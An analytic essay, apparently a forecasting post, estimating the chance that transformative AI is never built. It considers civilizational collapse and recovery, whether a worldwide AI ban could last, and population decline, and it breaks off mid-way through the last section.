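Jehn (2024) is less sure that hunter-gatherers would take up farming again. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and have farmed for only the last 5% or so. The usual explanation is that the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago. If that is right, farming would return quickly as long as the climate stayed suitable, and the main danger would be a catastrophe that made the climate unstable for thousands of years. Survivors would also have crops and animals already bred over millennia, so many would never have to stop farming.

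Jehn estimates that a full recovery from hunting and gathering would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming that conditions are good and no step fails. He adds up three stages. Establishing farming takes about 2,000 years, as it did in the Near East. Going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state takes about 2,500 years, the typical growth period in 23 regional histories that two researchers compared. Industrialising takes about 500 more.

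### Industry began once

Jehn thinks survivors would likely get back to pre-industrial levels in a few thousand years, because the middle stage of recovery has happened many times. But industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so Jehn considers it "quite uncertain" that survivors would get further.

Britain is the only country known to have industrialised independently, and we can learn little about how hard industrialisation is from a single case. By the eighteenth century trade linked most of the world, so British methods reached other countries before any of them could industrialise on their own. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery by about 1100, and some historians think it came close to industrialising. But William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) concedes in its endnotes that people in the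 Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming near industrial technology. Nobody knows whether they would eventually have industrialised.

The competing-risks formula shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the conditions for industry arise at random in a farming society, with a constant chance each year, and only natural extinction can prevent this. Britain industrialised roughly 10,000 years after farming began. If the chance of industrialising by then was 50%, the average wait is about 14,400 years. If humanity was lucky and the chance was only 10%, the average wait is about 95,000 years. The table gives the probability that industry comes before extinction, using two of the upper limits on the natural extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived.

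| Chance of industry within 10,000 years of farming | Average wait | Extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year | Extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,400 years | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 95,000 years | 48% | 90% |

Even if the first industrial revolution was lucky, a second would probably happen before humanity died out from natural causes, unless the natural extinction rate is near the higher limit. This calculation assumes a world like the one before 1750, but survivors of a collapse would have less coal and far more knowledge and metal.

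### Coal, scrap metal and books

Britain's first steam engines wasted most of their fuel and were worth running only because coal was cheap, especially at the mines. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, asks whether anyone could have tested such engines without readily mined coal (quoted in Subrealism, *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels*, 2016). People have since extracted much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach.

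Wind and water could replace some fossil fuels in a rebuilt civilization. In an essay quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines a society that connects simple generators to windmills and waterwheels, then builds hydroelectric dams and runs electric trains. Such a society could do without most combustion engines, but it would struggle to get enough heat to make steel, cement, glass and brick, which all require high temperatures. In an extract on Gizmodo, Dartnell says people underestimate this dependence on fossil fuels.

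Expensive energy is the most plausible reason a recovery would stall permanently. Charcoal burns hot enough to smelt iron, and Brazilian firms still make some of their iron with it, but it takes a lot of wood. Wood was the largest input in pre-industrial iron-making by an order of magnitude, according to ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a blog on ancient and medieval history. A society that relied on charcoal would have to choose between using land for trees and using it for food. If energy stayed expensive, output might never grow faster than population for long, and people would remain too poor to pay for research.

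Survivors would need less heat than the first industrialists because they could melt down scrap steel, which takes much less energy than smelting ore. A smaller population would also need less land, but that helps only up to a point. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter on collapse, argues that 80 million people without accessible coal would find it extremely hard to industrialise.

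MacAskill thought losing coal would reduce the chance of recovery modestly, and his rough estimates in the book were 95% with coal and 90% without. But MacAskill (2022) also wrote that the only other detailed treatment he knew, Dartnell's, "unfortunately concludes that reindustrialisation without fossil fuels would be difficult". A large part of the evidence on coal is therefore one researcher's guess and one essay.

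Knowledge may matter more than fuel for rebuilding. MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies, and he expects knowledge of industrial processes to outlast a collapse. Knowing about germ theory and crop rotation would save survivors centuries of trial and error. Practical skills are easier to lose. For more than a thousand years, Europeans largely forgot how to make Roman concrete even though the Pantheon was still standing, and people on the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes.

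Libraries and ruins would help survivors much less after 5,000 years than after 100. Paper rots within a few centuries except in dry places, and MacAskill notes that modern reinforced concrete begins to degrade after twenty years. To benefit from the books, survivors would have to rebuild within a few centuries or keep copying texts that nobody could yet use.

The speed of recovery also depends on whether anyone outside can help. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn leaves out such help and uses 500 years. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population within a decade of the atomic bomb, with help from the rest of Japan. The city of Rome took some 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak population.

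After a worldwide collapse, no unaffected society would be left to help others rebuild. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, Kemp expects a modern collapse to be long and worse than any before it, because a single interconnected system now covers the world. The publisher's description goes further and calls a future collapse probably "global, swift and irreversible". The connections between countries are good evidence that a collapse would spread fast, but weaker evidence that it would be irreversible. Recovery would depend on what people could do with the remains, and over centuries separate regions could again become able to help one another rebuild.

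### Chips and large-scale computing

A society with railways and power stations would still be a long way from advanced AI. The first public power stations opened in 1882, engineers at Bell Labs made a transistor in 1947, and large language models followed about seventy years later.

Chip-making is also unusually easy to lose. Textbooks explain how a transistor works, but a leading plant's productivity depends heavily on its engineers' experience, and those engineers would have died long before a collapsed society could use their skills. Even TSMC needs about five years to get a new plant into production. Scavenged chips would work for a while, but rebuilders could not train a large model on them centuries later. They would also lack the data, since most of the text used to train today's models exists only on drives that fail within decades.

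None of these obstacles looks permanent. Engineers have already invented every step of chip-making once, without knowing whether the next would work. Rebuilders might remember that silicon can compute and that large neural networks learn from examples, and either fact would spare them many dead ends. The Soviet Union, which knew an atomic bomb was possible, tested its first in 1949, only four years after the United States, though MacAskill points out that spying helped more than historians first realised. Rebuilders could not spy on a working project and would have to rely on whatever records survived.

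A rebuilt civilization would probably need a large population to reach advanced AI. Making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers, and those suppliers need many customers to cover their costs. A rebuilt world of 300 million people might develop electronics but take much longer to afford data centres.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gave a 69% chance of recovery in March 2024, 75% in October 2025 and 61% in June 2026. These forecasts assume that humanity doesn't go extinct in the first 20 years. The 69% figure has circulated incorrectly as the chance that humanity, having fallen below 400 million, would exceed one billion by the year 3000. Only 31 people had answered by June 2026, so a few new forecasters could easily have caused the drop from 75%.

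Fifty-six respondents to Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) expected the population to take 1,300 years to exceed one billion again. That implies growth of about 0.18% a year, more than four times the average that MacAskill calculates for 10,000 BC to AD 1700. At that rate, a population of 400 million would need about 1,400 years to reach 5 billion, well past the year 3000. The two forecasts are compatible only if larger groups of survivors recover much faster. Neither question covers technology, and a world of 5 billion people could still be mostly agricultural.

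### A model with repeated collapses

A small model can combine these steps and allow for more than one collapse. Its four states are industrial, collapsed, TAI and extinct. An industrial civilization has a yearly hazard *a* of building TAI, *c* of collapsing and *e* of going extinct. A collapsed civilization becomes industrial again with probability *q*. Otherwise it dies out or stagnates until the Earth is uninhabitable, and the model treats both as extinction.

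Let P be the probability that an industrial civilization eventually builds TAI. Its industrial period ends in TAI with probability a/(a + c + e) and in collapse with probability c/(a + c + e). After a collapse it gets back to where it started with probability q, and its chance of TAI is then P again. So

P = a/(a + c + e) + c/(a + c + e) × q × P,

and solving for P gives

P = a/(a + e + c(1 − q)).

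This is the earlier long-run formula for two competing hazards, with e + c(1 − q) as the hazard of permanent events. If recovery is certain, collapse drops out. If recovery has an 85% chance, each collapse counts as 15% of a permanent event.

Estimates of q, the probability of recovery after collapse, are only guesses. In 2024, the maker of an online calculator for models of this kind estimated an 85% chance of going from pre-industrial to industrial society. Five other people who used the calculator gave estimates from 51% to 100%. They also estimated the chance of the next step, from early industry to technology on the level of nuclear weapons. Multiplying each person's two estimates gives between 41% and 98%, with a median of about 83%, so 85% is a reasonable central value for recovery as a whole.

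The table uses the tournament experts' extinction hazard of 0.02% a year. The lower collapse hazard, 0.1%, is close to the tournament's estimates for non-AI catastrophes, so it is probably too high for the loss of industry. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 10% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of people. The last four columns give the probability that TAI is never built, assuming it is possible.

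| TAI hazard | Collapse hazard | No recovery | q = 40% | q = 85% | q = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 1% | 33.8% | 23.7% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% | 9.9% |

Whether civilization would recover matters little to someone who expects TAI soon, because a collapse is then unlikely to come first. In the second row, a collapse precedes both TAI and extinction in only 4.7% of histories, so the chance that TAI is never built stays between about 0.9% and 5.7% whatever happens after a collapse. In the last two rows, beliefs about recovery can change that chance by more than 25 percentage points.

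The formula unrealistically treats a rebuilt civilization as a copy of ours. A rebuilt civilization would have to start with steam engines or their equivalent and spend perhaps two centuries unable to build TAI. If the hazards of collapse and extinction were the same during those centuries, the 1.7% in the second row would rise to 2.0%. A rebuilt civilization might also be poorer and less stable. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp argues that societies become unstable once they reach a high level of inequality and hierarchy, and a collapse would not stop a new society from becoming just as unequal. If rebuilt civilizations had TAI and collapse hazards of 0.5% each, the 1.7% would become 2.3%.

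Each civilization might also leave fewer resources for the next by using up the remaining coal and phosphate and scattering metals too thinly to collect. If the chance of recovery were 85% after the first collapse, 60% after the second, 30% after the third and zero after that, the result in the second row would barely change, because only about 1 history in 500 contains a second collapse. In the third row, more than 9% of histories contain one, and the chance that TAI is never built would rise from 7.8% to 11.1%. Repeated collapse is therefore a serious concern only for people who think that industrial civilization is fragile and TAI is far away.

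### Whether a rebuilt society would refuse

Survivors might also choose not to build advanced AI even if they could. If AI had helped cause the collapse, their descendants might teach that it must never return, and some might not want modern civilization back. According to the description of *Goliath's Curse*, past collapses were usually a blessing for most of the population because they freed people from unequal and extractive states.

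Refusal would prevent TAI permanently only if every society kept refusing for as long as it was able to build it. If 20 independent societies each had a 1% chance per century of changing their minds, the chance that all 20 would still refuse after a thousand years would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Independence protects scattered survivors from extinction, but it makes a shared taboo less likely to last, because one society could break it by building AI. A common religion or a single dominant empire would make the taboo more durable, because the societies would no longer decide separately.

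The warning about AI might also fade over thousands of years. If it didn't, the society would still remember that AI is possible and powerful, which would tempt any ruler who wanted an advantage over a rival.

In the model, a rebuilt society's reluctance to build TAI makes little difference. If the society's TAI hazard were 0.1% a year instead of 2%, the second row's figure would rise from 1.7% to 2.7%. Complete and lasting refusal would raise it to 5.7%, the same as no recovery.

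Haydn Belfield, in his chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, considers it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or be permanent, though he can't rule out either. He thinks it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Those systems would affect how willing that world was to build AI and how it used it.

### The time available

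Some people think that even a very slow recovery would hardly matter. MacAskill uses 500 million years as a cautious estimate of how long the Earth will remain habitable for humans, and Jehn's 5,000-year recovery is a hundred-thousandth of that. A recovery ten times slower would still leave almost all of that time.

Natural extinction sets a much earlier limit on repeated recoveries. At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 0.6% chance of dying out during a 5,000-year recovery. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 5.6%. One recovery is therefore fairly safe, but a hundred would take 500,000 years, and even at the lower rate humanity would have a 44% chance of dying out in that time.

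A long delay before rebuilding would also repair only some of the damage. Forests grow back within centuries, and much of the excess carbon dioxide would leave the air within about ten thousand years, so a late civilization might have a better climate than an early one. But coal takes tens of millions of years to form. If industry requires cheap coal and survivors used up the last of it, humanity would probably go extinct before more formed.

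## Whether a worldwide ban on advanced AI could last indefinitely

Unlike extinction, which would have to happen only once to prevent transformative AI (TAI) permanently, a worldwide ban would have to keep working every year, because the engineers, the electricity and the reasons for wanting AI would still exist. A ban could therefore keep TAI from ever being built only if the yearly chance of a lapse fell towards zero, or if another event permanently prevented TAI while the ban was in force.

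### Pauses, conditional bans and permanent bans

A pause stops work on advanced AI for a stated time, such as six months. A conditional ban stops it until the world meets certain conditions, however long that takes. A permanent ban forbids the work for good. The best-known recent proposals are all conditional.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories ranging from the neural network pioneer Hinton to the political strategist Steve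 Bannon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of extinction, has written a treaty to prevent its premature creation. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its governance team meant the November 2025 text as one example of what such a treaty could look like. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the training of AI models and bans research that makes them more capable. Its final articles give it "unlimited duration", but MIRI's researchers want it to last only until superintelligence is safe to build, which they think could take decades. The last of the six stages they lay out is the safe creation of superintelligence. Possible conditions for lifting the treaty include a years-long record of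 success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, called for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", but its preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that the pair propose a treaty without an end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do it safely.

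All three proposals concern superintelligence, which is a higher bar than TAI. MIRI's draft would stop progress earlier than its title suggests, before any AI could automate AI research, but it would let people keep using existing models and encourage specialised ones for work such as drug discovery. The models that exist when a ban begins might take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, and if they could do so while the ban was in force, TAI would arrive legally. This becomes more likely the later a ban on superintelligence begins.

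### Policy in December 2026

No government has adopted anything close to these drafts, and the company most willing to slow down has delayed training by only weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called that very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates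 the effect.

Amodei is asking for slower AI development, not a ban. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that progress "will still seem fast". Two months later, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

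Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies slowing down when they choose. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The main treaty on those missiles, signed in 1987, ended when the United States withdrew in 2019, which makes it an awkward model for a lasting ban.

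Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. The three major bills on frontier AI before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would prefer an immediate pause in AI research followed by a hard push for an international deal. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he recalls that the team tried to write an ending with a long slowdown but struggled to make it realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were very hard to justify. The group has since published a plan for an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes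 the aim as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears, which again concerns timing.

A ban would have to begin before transformative AI is built, and Metaculus forecasters expect general AI around 2030. A disaster could make governments act sooner than they now intend, but rivals would still have to agree on inspecting one another's data centres within a few years.

### What a ban would need in order to last

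For a ban to last indefinitely, every country able to build advanced AI would have to join it or be too weak to defy it. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, and a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere perhaps a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025 and cover the time needed to reach the frontier, not superintelligence.

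The coalition would also have to know how everyone was using their chips. Monitoring is the strongest part of the case for a ban, since training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

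Better algorithms weaken these limits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so the largest cluster that escapes monitoring would need to run continuously for two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. After four years at that pace, the same ability would take 1/81 of the computation, and the unmonitored cluster could match today's two-year run in nine days. A single invention can also bring faster progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

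The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to 10% a year, the 81-fold erosion would take 46 years instead of four. That is long enough for a conditional ban but not a permanent one. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI's researchers doubt is possible and call morally undesirable. A lasting ban would have to nearly stop algorithmic progress in every country, including in fields that nobody now regards as AI, such as the study of how brains compute.

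Governments could monitor researchers more easily than ideas. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's count, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track their jobs and pay them to do something else. But millions of people know the basics of machine learning, and a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Over a century the experts would die and much of their practical skill would be lost, but the published papers would remain.

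Finally, each generation would have to renew the ban. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, so a 300-year ban would go through about a hundred. It would need a 99.3% chance of surviving each one to have even odds of surviving them all. Any member could also leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would first have to give up its AI chips or make them unusable, and other members could still attack its data centres if it resumed the work. These terms would deter a small country, but it is harder to see who would enforce them against the United States or China.

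### How long earlier prohibitions held

People sometimes give up useful technologies. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys of AI researchers, has collected examples of technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives to use them. The table lists prohibitions that people often cite as precedents for AI.

| Prohibition | In force | How fully it held |
|---|---|---|
| Ming China's ban on private sea trade | 1371–1567 | Smugglers evaded it, and the court finally relaxed it |
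| Tokugawa Japan's limits on firearms | 1600s–1850s | Gun-making shrank, but villagers kept many guns |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out; North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start |
| Reproductive cloning of humans | Since the late 1990s | Many national bans, no confirmed birth |
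| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | Signed 1996, never in force | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested |
| Editing the genes of future children | Various national laws | A Chinese scientist did it in 2018 and went to prison |

The two oldest cases lasted longest, and in both a single government controlled the territory. Tokugawa Japan had ended its civil wars and kept foreigners at a distance, so its rulers had little need for better guns. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan rearmed within a generation. Ming China's restrictions did not apply in Europe, where shipbuilders kept improving their ships. A worldwide ban would have no such outsiders, so these cases are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. Each lasted only about two centuries, and neither was complete.

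The modern cases allow a crude estimate of how soon someone does what a ban forbids. The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect. India tested a nuclear device four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and again two years after the 1996 test ban opened for signature. The first gene-edited babies were born six years after the CRISPR editing tool was invented. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep was born. Added together, these periods contain four breaches in about 42 years, or roughly one a decade. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it suggests that keeping the yearly breach rate of an AI ban to 1% would be a considerable achievement.

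Most of these prohibitions survived breaches. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a success because it has kept the number of nuclear states lower than many people expected. But partial success would not be enough for a ban on superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* says in its notes that a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. A secret AI project would, however, need far more hardware than a secret germ laboratory, at least until algorithms improved.

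The bans that held best were also on things few people badly wanted. Cloning a child offers little that ordinary reproduction does not. Biological weapons are hard to aim, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. But advanced AI could bring wealth, medical advances and military superiority. A better parallel may be strong encryption, which the United States controlled as a munition until 1996. By then businesses wanted it, and the software was easy to copy.

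### A 1% chance of lapse each year

If a ban has a constant chance λ of lapsing each year, the probability that it is still in force after t years is e^(−λt). At 1% a year, the ban has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years and a 5% chance of lasting 300. At any constant rate above zero, the chance that the ban survives approaches zero over time.

However, a ban only has to last until some other event, such as extinction, makes TAI permanently impossible. If such events have an annual hazard of c, the chance that one comes before the ban lapses is c/(λ + c). The last column of the table uses the 0.07% a year that Ord's estimates imply for causes other than AI, and assumes that TAI follows soon after a lapse.

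| Yearly chance of lapse | Half-life | Still in force after 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years | Permanent catastrophe before lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 5% | 0.01% | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 5% | 0.005% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 74% | 37% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 97% | 90% | 88% |

For a ban to have any chance of lasting indefinitely by itself, its yearly lapse rates must add up to a finite total. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and halves every 50 years. The total is 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or 0.72, which gives the ban a 49% chance of never lapsing. A slower decline may not be enough. If the rate after t years is 1/(100 + t), it also starts at 1% and falls to 0.25% after 300 years. But the chance that the ban is still in force is 100/(100 + t), which is 25% after 300 years, 1% after about 10,000 years, and approaches zero over time.

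As with the hazard of TAI, a forecaster who is unsure of the lapse rate should calculate the ban's chance of survival at each possible rate and average those chances, rather than average the rates first. With even odds on a fragile ban that lapses at 3% a year and a firm one that lapses at 0.1%, the chance of lasting 300 years is 37%, nearly all of it from the firm case. Using the average rate of 1.55% would give only 1%. If the ban is still in force after a century, the forecaster should be 95% sure that it is the firm kind. The ban would then seem to have grown stronger with age, although its lapse rate had never changed.

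### What could make the lapse rate fall

A taboo might make a worldwide ban on advanced AI last indefinitely. People who grow up under a prohibition tend to treat it as natural, and officials who once argued for lifting it eventually retire. No government now openly defends biological weapons, though several once had programmes to develop them. If AI had caused a disaster before the ban, people would have a vivid reason for the taboo from the start.

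However, every generation would contain people with a strong personal reason to want the ban lifted. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would cure ageing and extend that to 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x below about 97%. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. But voters and rulers are existing people, and the old and the sick would gain the most from building superintelligence soon.

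Part of Bostrom's argument also favours a durable ban. If medicine cured ageing without superintelligence, each person would lose much less by waiting, and he thinks it could then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. Even so, he concludes that somewhat impatient people who expected a much better life afterwards would still want to build superintelligence eventually. A taboo could outlast such reasoning, as many taboos do, but it would have to do so in every society at once.

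A stable world government would remove that last difficulty. Suppose 20 states can each build advanced AI and each has a 0.05% chance a year of breaking the ban. The ban would then have about a 1% chance of lapsing each year. Under one government with the same 0.05% chance, it would have a half-life of nearly 1,400 years. That government would also share the Tokugawa shoguns' advantage of having no rival to fear. But it could lift the ban more easily than 20 states could, since nobody outside could object or retaliate. Without a race, it might also think it could build AI slowly and carefully, and many supporters of a ban would agree to end one on that condition.

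The economist Bryan Caplan described a darker version in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Totalitarian states have tended to fall in war or to soften when a founder died and less committed successors took over. The example of richer, freer countries also weakened them. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours, and Caplan suggested that better surveillance, longer lives for leaders and loyalty tests might solve the problem of succession. He guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk.

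Even if Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting world totalitarian regime is right, most of it shouldn't count toward the probability that TAI is never built. If TAI is likely within decades, a regime that arises in 2600 will come too late to prevent it. The regime would also have to want a ban. Its rulers might fear AI as a rival, but they would have at least as much reason to want it for surveillance and weapons design. Ord's estimate of existential risk already includes lasting tyrannies, so a forecaster who uses it should not add their probability again.

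AI that already exists when the ban begins could help enforce it, since software can read far more messages and inspect far more chip records than any police force. If surveillance improved faster than the methods of evading it, the lapse rate would fall for a reason that doesn't depend on people remembering or believing in the case for the ban.

Bostrom's reservation about plateaus limits this argument, because AI-driven control powerful enough to transform the world would itself be TAI. A system able to monitor every laboratory and computer on Earth for thousands of years would surely be that powerful. It is therefore doubtful that any AI surveillance system could be strong enough to enforce the ban but too weak to transform society.

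Without one of these forces, the lapse rate would probably rise over time, as advances in neighbouring fields made the forbidden work easier. MIRI's researchers think the ban could also come under pressure if leaders suspected a secret project and had to weigh the risk that it succeeded against the risk of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### How a pause could become permanent

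A ban can also last without anyone intending it to. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" and one that governments keep extending without ever making it permanent.

He thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. A company that is ahead can spend its lead on extra safety work, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government's moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence rather than from a technical judgement. An international prohibition with tight enforcement is the most likely to become permanent, because work would stop everywhere. It could also lead towards a global totalitarian system, while loose enforcement would leave AI to secret projects and uncooperative states. He accepts that the United States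 and China might usefully agree to a short halt in large training runs.

Bostrom suggests two ways the launch of advanced AI could be postponed indefinitely. First, leaders may weigh immediate drawbacks far more heavily than distant ones, and so put off the launch each time the date arrives. Second, even leaders with consistent preferences could delay forever if they are always healthy and middle-aged. Each group may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a similar group will have replaced it. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but not if one actor or one international body has wide discretion over timing.

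MIRI's draft would create something like that body. Its Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China, could weaken the main terms only by consensus, so either country could block a relaxation. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, a 15-member council would decide most matters by majority, which would make the rules easier to loosen or tighten.

A ban could also last indefinitely if lifting it required scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, because scientists may never reach that consensus if they are forbidden to build the systems they would need to test. Bostrom's models assume that safety research moves fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he favours moving quickly to that point and pausing there. In his models the best delay is usually a few months or years, and never launching is best only when the danger is extreme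 and safety research achieves almost nothing. A ban that began earlier would leave researchers to study weaker systems. MIRI's researchers reply that once AGI exists it may be too late to stop, and that pausing too long is a smaller mistake than pausing too briefly. They disagree with Bostrom about what governments should do, but both sides expect a strict worldwide ban to be hard to lift.

A ban that is hard to lift could still end. Leaders who keep putting off the decision to lift it, as Bostrom describes, reduce the chance that it ends by agreement, but not the chance that a member cheats, leaves or collapses. For the ban to last indefinitely, both chances would have to fall towards zero.

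Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an effective worldwide ban begins before TAI arrives, and a 5% chance that such a ban would never lapse. Suppose also that any other ban has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, and that the annual chance of an ordinary catastrophe that permanently prevents TAI is 0.07%. The chance that such a catastrophe happens before the ban lapses is then 6.5%. The possibility of a ban therefore adds 10% × (5% + 95% × 6.5%), or 1.1 percentage points, to the chance that nobody ever builds TAI. More than half of that comes from ordinary catastrophes during bans that would otherwise have ended. If the chance that a ban never lapses is 20%, the total is 2.5 points.

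## Population decline and the end of technological progress

Population decline could prevent transformative AI (TAI) from ever being built. Women in most rich countries have too few children to replace their own generation. If the rest of the world follows, each generation will contain fewer researchers than the one before, while the remaining ideas get harder to find. Progress could then level off at some finite amount of knowledge, and TAI might require more than that. Bostrom's plateau could therefore occur without a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop.

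### Births below replacement

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. These figures were still current in July 2026, when *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) put the peak in 2084. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD, a sustainability think tank, and more than half of all countries average fewer than 2.1.

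The decline could start sooner. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) cites two other research groups, one expecting the peak in the 2070s and the other in the 2060s. The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, and it still assumes that birth rates will recover somewhat where they are lowest. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde objects that this rebound "does not make a lot of sense" (quoted in Pielke, *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*).

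Projections to 2100 show only the start of the decline. Geruso and Spears extend them by assuming that every country's fertility eventually settles at 1.66 children per woman, the American level in 2020 and below the replacement rate of about 2.05. Births would then fall from 140 million a year to under 10 million by 2445, a level they say the world last saw around 800 BC. Births would fall that low by 2660 if fertility settled at 1.8, and by 2345 if it settled at 1.5.

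Geruso and Spears also cite a statistical projection that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300. Their own evidence comes from 27 countries with good records, where the average number of children women have over their lives has fallen below 1.9 and has not since risen above 2. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. But even Japan has been below replacement for only about 50 years, so the record is much better evidence about the next few decades than about the 2300s.

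### Jones's ceiling on knowledge

The economist Charles Jones worked out what a shrinking population would do to progress. The model in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, follows the stock of ideas, A, which determines how much each person can produce. Its growth rate is

Ȧ/A = α N^λ A^(−β).

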